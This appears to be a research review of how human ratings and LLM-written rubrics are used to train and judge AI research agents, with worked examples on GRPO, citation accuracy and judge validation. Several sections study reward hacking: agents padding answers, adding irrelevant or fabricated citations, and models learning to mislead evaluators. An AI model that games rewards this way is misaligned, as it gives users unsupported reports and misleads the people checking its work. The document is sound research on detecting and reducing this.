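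Accuracy is not a separate item in this order, although citations that a reader can verify count towards usefulness. The guidelines also suggest spending only 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, an annotator could read 2,400 to 3,600 words in that time, or two short reports once. Annotators who kept to that time can't have opened many sources.

Pairs of annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35).

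### Training the rubric writer and the agent

The rubric writer produces about 13 criteria per question, each with a weight. A judge model rates how well a report matches each criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

Suppose a rubric gives depth a weight of 5 and readability a weight of 3. Report A gets 0.8 for depth and 0.4 for readability, and report B gets 0.6 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.65 for A and 0.71 for B. If the annotators preferred A, the rubric has ranked the reports wrongly and gets −1. If readability had a weight of 1, A would win by 0.73 to 0.65, and the rubric would get +1. The rubric writer also gets a score from a language model for the quality of its criteria, and a penalty if the rubric is in the wrong format.

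Lv and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs they had held back, then used them to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent:

| Source of the rubrics | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Agent's score on DeepResearch Bench after training |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
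| Model trained on human preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The preference-trained rubrics did best on both tests. The first comparison is less certain because the test set has only about 565 pairs, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about four points.

Lv and colleagues treat the annotators' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for the rubrics, which would put the rubrics' 65.7% close to the best possible result. That limit is correct only if every pair is either completely clear or a coin toss. If all pairs were equally difficult, the same agreement would mean that each annotator chose the generally preferred report 83% of the time, and a perfect rubric would match the majority on 92% of pairs. The true limit could be anywhere between 71.4% and 92%, so the rubrics may have considerable room for improvement.

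An LLM judge scored the agent on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, and the agent's score rose from 41.8 to 49.3. The benchmark's human ratings cover much the same qualities, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Lv and colleagues report no measure of accuracy or citation support, so the rise doesn't establish that the agent became more accurate.

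The training also did little to reward the agent for accuracy. The model that scored its reports received the question, a criterion and the report, but no sources. Even if annotators had rejected a report because its citations didn't support its claims, the scoring model could have detected the problem only from signs in the text. Removing reports with evident errors beforehand also left fewer pairs from which the rubric writer could learn how much errors matter.

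### How training can magnify a flaw

In the Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning nearly as strongly as supporting ones. Suppose a reward model learns the same pattern and gives 1.0 point for a supporting citation and 0.9 for an irrelevant one. If a supporting citation takes two searches to find and an irrelevant one takes one, an agent limited to ten searches can earn 5 points with supporting citations or 9 with irrelevant ones. Training would then push the agent toward irrelevant citations, even though the reward model gives each supporting citation a slightly higher score.

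The training algorithm can make a small bias more powerful. Lv and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares reports on the same question. In its usual form, the strength of the signal from each report is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four reports receive rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 give the same advantages. So when reports are otherwise equally good, a preference for extra citations that adds only 0.02 to the reward can affect training as much as a real quality difference of 0.4.

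Training can also stop a feature from predicting quality. Longer reports may have been better on average when people rated them, perhaps because their writers had found more evidence. A reward model that learns to score longer reports higher would then be right fairly often. Once the agent can get the same reward by repeating itself, length no longer indicates that it found more evidence.

We can infer the direction of the change from this argument, but not its size. Training can reinforce irrelevant citations only if the agent sometimes produces them, and penalizing padding or stopping training early may limit the harm.

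### Evidence from trained systems

The development of *O-Researcher* (2026), an open research agent, shows report quality and citation accuracy moving in opposite directions. Its developers first trained a general model to imitate records of research by other AI systems, and then used reinforcement learning. An LLM judge supplied 60% of the reward by rating comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The rest depended on tool use and format. The last column below is an estimate that assumes "effective" citations are those that support their claims:

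| Stage | Report quality | Effective citations per report | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.4 | 9.0 | 44.3% | 11 |
| After imitation | 46.2 | 22.6 | 29.1% | 55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 26.0 | 32.0% | 55 |

Over the whole process, the number of effective citations almost tripled, while unsupported ones rose about fivefold. Accuracy fell during imitation, before any reward was involved, and recovered slightly during reinforcement learning, when reports also grew longer. The results show that a trained agent can become more impressive and less well supported, but not that a flawed reward was the cause.

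Reports can also get longer for other reasons. *Dr.Credit* (2026) rewards length directly, as 5% of the total reward up to a cap. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one agent added claims when it revised its own drafts, without a proportional increase in supported claims, even though it received no training between drafts.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *DR Tulu*. They updated the rubrics during training, using documents the agent had found and comparisons between its latest reports. They also instructed the model that wrote the rubrics to penalise new tricks, such as copying source passages word for word to raise citation precision. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on ScholarQA-CS2 from 72.3 to 88.3, and half of that score depends on citation precision and recall. This is evidence that training for better reports need not damage citations. However,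 the LLM judge used for this score agreed with people on only about half of the random pairs in Hwang and colleagues' study.

Rewarding correct answers may not improve citations either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested three search agents trained to answer questions correctly. In the model they were trained from, about one in seven cited sentences had a citation that appeared to be added after the fact. Two of the agents did about the same, and the third did slightly worse. All three were given fixed passages, so the result may differ when they search for themselves.

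The clearest evidence that an incomplete reward can do harm comes from a study of answers shorter than research reports. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that mostly reward an answer for including something. Three frontier models compared its medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

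Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same problem and tested a remedy. When they rewarded only rubric coverage, medical answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. If sentences stayed about the same length, correct and necessary text doubled, but other text rose about fivefold. Adding two rubric items for correct and necessary content raised the share only to 27.6%.

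Making correct and necessary content half of the reward worked much better. Ryu and colleagues combined its share (precision) with coverage of the rubric (recall):

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with full coverage but 25% precision earns 0.40 under this formula, compared with 0.63 from a simple average. With the new reward, precision reached 53.2%, and answers were less than half as long as with the coverage reward. Coverage was slightly lower, at 32.5% rather than 35.7%. GPT-5.4 preferred the new model's answers to the original model's in 68.0% of comparisons, compared with 3.1% for the model trained with the coverage reward.

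These two studies changed the reward or the instructions to the judges, so they provide stronger evidence about cause than the results for *O-Researcher*. But their models were not research agents, and language models wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested invented citations more directly, using open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models trained further after the initial stage, but generally not in the original models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. It chose the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

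A judge who counts sources would therefore reward models that invent more of them. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, getting a high score at the expense of the real goal, is possible but unproven. The models may have been following the instruction to provide citations, and fabrication did not increase most where the theory predicted. To settle the question, an experiment would have to change the reward during training. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose study Naboulsi considers the closest precedent, found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it.

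None of these experiments ran the most direct test of whether training magnifies the mistakes people make. That test would be to train one research agent on human ratings with a known flaw and another on ratings without it, then check both agents' reports against their sources.

### Validating LLM judges against people

Developers also use human ratings to decide whether they can trust an LLM judge. For the *DEER* benchmark, Han and colleagues collected two expert ratings of each of 45 reports. Five LLM judges then rated the reports with increasingly detailed instructions:

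| Instructions to the LLM judges | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.63 | 68% |
| Separate dimensions added | 0.66 | 77% |
| 101 detailed rubric items added | 0.64 | 76% |
| Expert guidance for each question added | 0.73 | 84% |
| *Two human experts* | *0.81* | *79%* |

The expert guidance helped because it listed what a good report on each question should contain, whereas the detailed items alone did not help. The guidance also made the five LLM judges more consistent with one another, raising Krippendorff's alpha from 0.33 to 0.55. The improvement depends on specialists writing and reviewing guidance for every question, so it may not carry over to questions that lack it.

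The LLM judges agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other by pairwise agreement, but less by correlation. The higher pairwise figure doesn't show that the models judge better than experts. If Han and colleagues compared the models with the average of two expert ratings, averaging would have removed some of the individual quirks that lower agreement between experts. The sample is also small. If the 45 reports are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.73 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.84.

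### When people and models miss the same errors

A judge can agree closely with people and still be unreliable. Suppose specialists compare 100 pairs in which one report is accurate and the other is more polished but contains a serious error. They notice the error in 60 pairs and choose the accurate report. In the other 40, they choose the polished one. Two LLM judges then assess the same pairs:

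| | Accurate report chosen when specialists chose it | Accurate report chosen when specialists missed the error | Agreement with specialists | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 90% | 58% |
| Judge B | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose judge A, even though judge B never makes a mistake. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of agreement more precise.

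The 60% detection rate is within the range estimated for the *DeepFact* specialists working alone. It is less clear how often LLM judges miss the same errors as people. In adversarial tests by Zhao and colleagues, standard LLM judges were vulnerable to superficial cues, which can mislead people too. Hwang and colleagues' judge agreed more often with near-experts than with deep experts, though the sample was small.

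Han and colleagues' scores for report quality and information integrity can differ widely. GPT-5.2 without web search scored higher than OpenAI's deep research system on all five measures of report quality. On information integrity, which depends on checking claims and citations, it scored 2.1 out of 10, while the deep research system scored 7.0. A low integrity score can mean that sources are missing rather than that the claims are false. Even so, training an agent on the quality scores alone could discourage it from searching.

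### Rewarding verified claims

Training can instead include a separate reward for claims that pass a check. *Thomson* (2026) extracts claims from a report and compares them with evidence, which discourages padding with unsupported statements. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores citations claim by claim and penalises uncited factual claims, so an agent can't avoid the check by leaving out citations.

An agent can also earn these rewards without writing a good report, by copying its sources, making only safe and obvious claims, or faithfully repeating a bad study. The rewards must be paired with a separate measure of coverage, since a report with one well-supported sentence would otherwise get full marks. The checker is usually a language model that makes mistakes, and training may teach the agent to exploit them.

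Cost is another limit. Han and colleagues' full evaluation costs $0.50 to $1 per report, so one pass through Lv and colleagues' training questions would cost about $18,000 to $36,000. This is far cheaper than human checking, but repeated passes would multiply the cost.

### Collecting better human ratings

Another option is to accept a human rating only after the rater has checked some of the report's claims. At 10 to 15 minutes per judgement, Lv and colleagues' dataset took annotators roughly 3,500 hours. Having one specialist check ten key claims in every report would take about 31,000 hours, nine times as long, and cost about $940,000 at $30 an hour.

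A cheaper compromise is to check 500 pairs in this way, for about $83,000, and keep them out of training. Developers could use them to test how often a reward model prefers the more accurate report. This would not correct the other ratings, but it would reveal errors that the raters and the reward model both overlook and ordinary validation misses, provided the specialists' checks were thorough enough.

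Developers can also keep labels open to revision, as *DeepFact* does for single claims, and preference labels may need this even more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that identical content in an existing dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests having people rate items again to find unstable labels. If an agent has already learned from a label that is later corrected, the developer has to retrain the reward model and then the agent.

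Old labels can become less useful even when they are correct, because training changes the reports. In one medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak model decided whether answers met each criterion. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. A check done only before training would have missed this increase, so people need to judge new reports as training proceeds.
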